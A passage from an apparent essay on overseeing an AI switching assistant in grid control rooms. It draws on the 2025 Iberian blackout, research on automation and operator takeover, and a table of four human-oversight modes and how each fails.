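The entire collapse would fit between two Grid2Op steps, so an agent could train there indefinitely without encountering such an event. Grid2Op can still be useful for studying congestion, but a good score in it is not evidence of how an agent would handle voltage collapse. More detailed dynamic simulators can reproduce these events if engineers know the relay settings, but they need a separate simulation for each event and setting, which makes them slow for trial-and-error learning.

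Parties with a stake in the answer disagree about how foreseeable the blackout of 28 April 2025 was. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, maintains in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that events went far beyond N-1, counting up to "N-12", and that it had planned on the assumption that all generators would meet their obligations. That count seems too high, because it includes generators that failed to absorb enough reactive power, and many of the trips followed from earlier ones. EPRI, a US research institute, wrote its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations. The review stresses that voltages had entered the emergency range that morning and that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled than on any other day of 2025 for which EPRI had records.

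The expert panel's findings suggest that there were warning signs before the blackout. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that gaps between expected and actual reactive power had occurred in Spain before. Red Eléctrica's account describes a "prelude" shortly after 11:00, when railway transformers disconnected although the grid's voltage was within limits. Generator compliance was therefore an assumption that could have been monitored. An envelope could, for instance, require generators to deliver at least 90 per cent of the planned reactive power, with an alarm when they don't.

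Albustami and Taha built a checker for this kind of failure. It estimates the voltage at each relay in the seconds after an event, and does not label a plant safe if its relay data are insufficient. In a simulated 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' time window. In real use, the checker would depend on relay settings that the grid operator may not have.

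### People as the fallback

When the checker rejects everything or the grid leaves the envelope, the usual plan is for an operator to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this plan is flawed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. Operators have to watch a system that rarely fails, although people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when little happens. They then have to take over after months without practice, in an unusual situation that demands more skill than routine work. Bainbridge also noted that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

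Later experiments support much of this, though most come from other fields. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) found that people monitoring a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes detected fewer hazards as the drive went on. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator resumed control without time pressure. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, so a system designed for the average driver would give the slowest drivers far too little time.

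A grid operator who takes over has to understand the network, which takes longer than taking hold of a steering wheel. The power station's response time leaves five minutes to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do. If the assistant uses three of those minutes on proposals that the checker rejects, the operator has two left. The company could require the assistant to hand over after one minute, which would lose some good solutions but make the fallback more credible.

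Operators can also be too busy to take over well. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage control on the morning of the Iberian blackout, and notes that rapid switching can happen faster than operators' tools can show its consequences.

On loss of skill, Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator.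 The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the automation. This trouble with mental tasks is a concern for control rooms, where nearly all the skill is mental.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy, but it adds some risk. Suppose operators work one shift in ten without the assistant. Each of the 20 operators then makes about 18 consequential decisions a year unaided. If the assistant is twice as safe as they are, as in the earlier example, this adds roughly one dangerous decision every three years. The company could reduce this risk by leaving the checker on, since a power-flow check works just as well on a person's decision. Practice in a simulator avoids the risk, but operators know that it is an exercise.

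Technical fallbacks need real tests as much as human takeovers do. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that after the Iberian blackout, several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local power stations failed, and operators had to restore those areas from neighbouring ones. Spain's competition regulator has warned that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

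### Four oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme for human involvement has four modes. They describe when to choose each mode but not how it fails, so the last column is based on the evidence above.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation | Actions too fast for people | The event differs from those the safeguards were designed for |
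| Human-on-the-loop | Supervise and can interrupt | Steady operation, predictive maintenance | Trouble develops faster than the supervisor can notice and understand it |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve each action | Restoring service, reconfiguring the network | Approval becomes a habit, takes too long, or relies on the same wrong data as the AI |
| Human-in-command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises | The limits rest on an assumption that nobody monitors |

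The Iberian grid had non-AI versions of at least two of these failures. The first was human-in-the-loop control of a task that had to be done in seconds. Operators connected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The second was automatic load shedding, which worked as designed but added to the original problem. Load shedding cuts consumption when generation runs short, and cutting consumption also raises the voltage. Neither more human control nor more automation would have been the right remedy for both failures.

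Sharma and Pursiainen expect one system to combine several modes or switch between them. The switching assistant could have operators approve substation splits while managers set the operating envelope. Each change of mode is a handover, and everyone in the control room has to know which mode applies. An operator who believes the assistant is waiting for approval, when it already has authority to act, may see a line open and look for a fault.

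### What a change should reopen

Repeating every test after every change would be so expensive that the company would probably stop making improvements or stop reporting them. Asking which evidence the change affects is more practical.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the AI model | Quality of proposals, false clearance rate, operators' sense of its weak spots | Simulator tests, some comparisons with real outcomes, then shadow running |
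| New interface | Reliance, workload, time to decide | Sessions with operators in the simulator |
| New neighbour, or a neighbour that adopts AI | Everything about border cases | Joint exercises, then advisory use for those cases |
| Fewer or less experienced staff | Oversight and takeover | Takeover drills at the new staffing level |
| New lines, power stations or relay settings | The network model, and with it the checker | Comparison of calculated and measured values, replay, then shadow running |

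A new interface doesn't change the physics of the grid, so the company can keep its comparisons of simulated and measured line loadings. Companies are most likely to overlook changes in staffing, because the software stays the same. If the night shift goes from two operators to one, the assistant is unchanged but half as many people can take over from it. Digital Substation reports a similar recommendation from the Iberian investigation, that power stations should repeat restart tests every three years and after significant changes to their voltage regulators or protection.

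Incidents should lead to changes in the simulator as well. Suppose that one evening the neighbour does open a line just after a substation split, and the first line reaches 108 per cent. Before adding that evening to the test scenarios, the company should run the incident in the old simulator. If the simulator shows 91 per cent, the way it represents the neighbour is wrong and should be corrected, because adding the scenario would only prepare the assistant for that one evening.

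After changing the simulated neighbour's behaviour, the company can rerun old tests. If 40 of 10,000 tests that passed earlier now fail, those 40 probably should not have passed, and some may involve proposals that operators still accept. The revised simulator could be wrong too, so the company should set aside some incidents when revising it and then check whether it predicts them.

All this requires good recordings. Digital Substation notes that investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations before the Iberian blackout because too few substations had fast, synchronised sensors. Near misses deserve the same investigation as accidents because they are more frequent and happen before anyone has lost power. In the Iberian case, for example, the railway transformers disconnected almost an hour and a half before the blackout. For the switching assistant, a comparable signal would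 be a border case in which the measured loading falls well outside its predicted range, even if the line stays within its limit.
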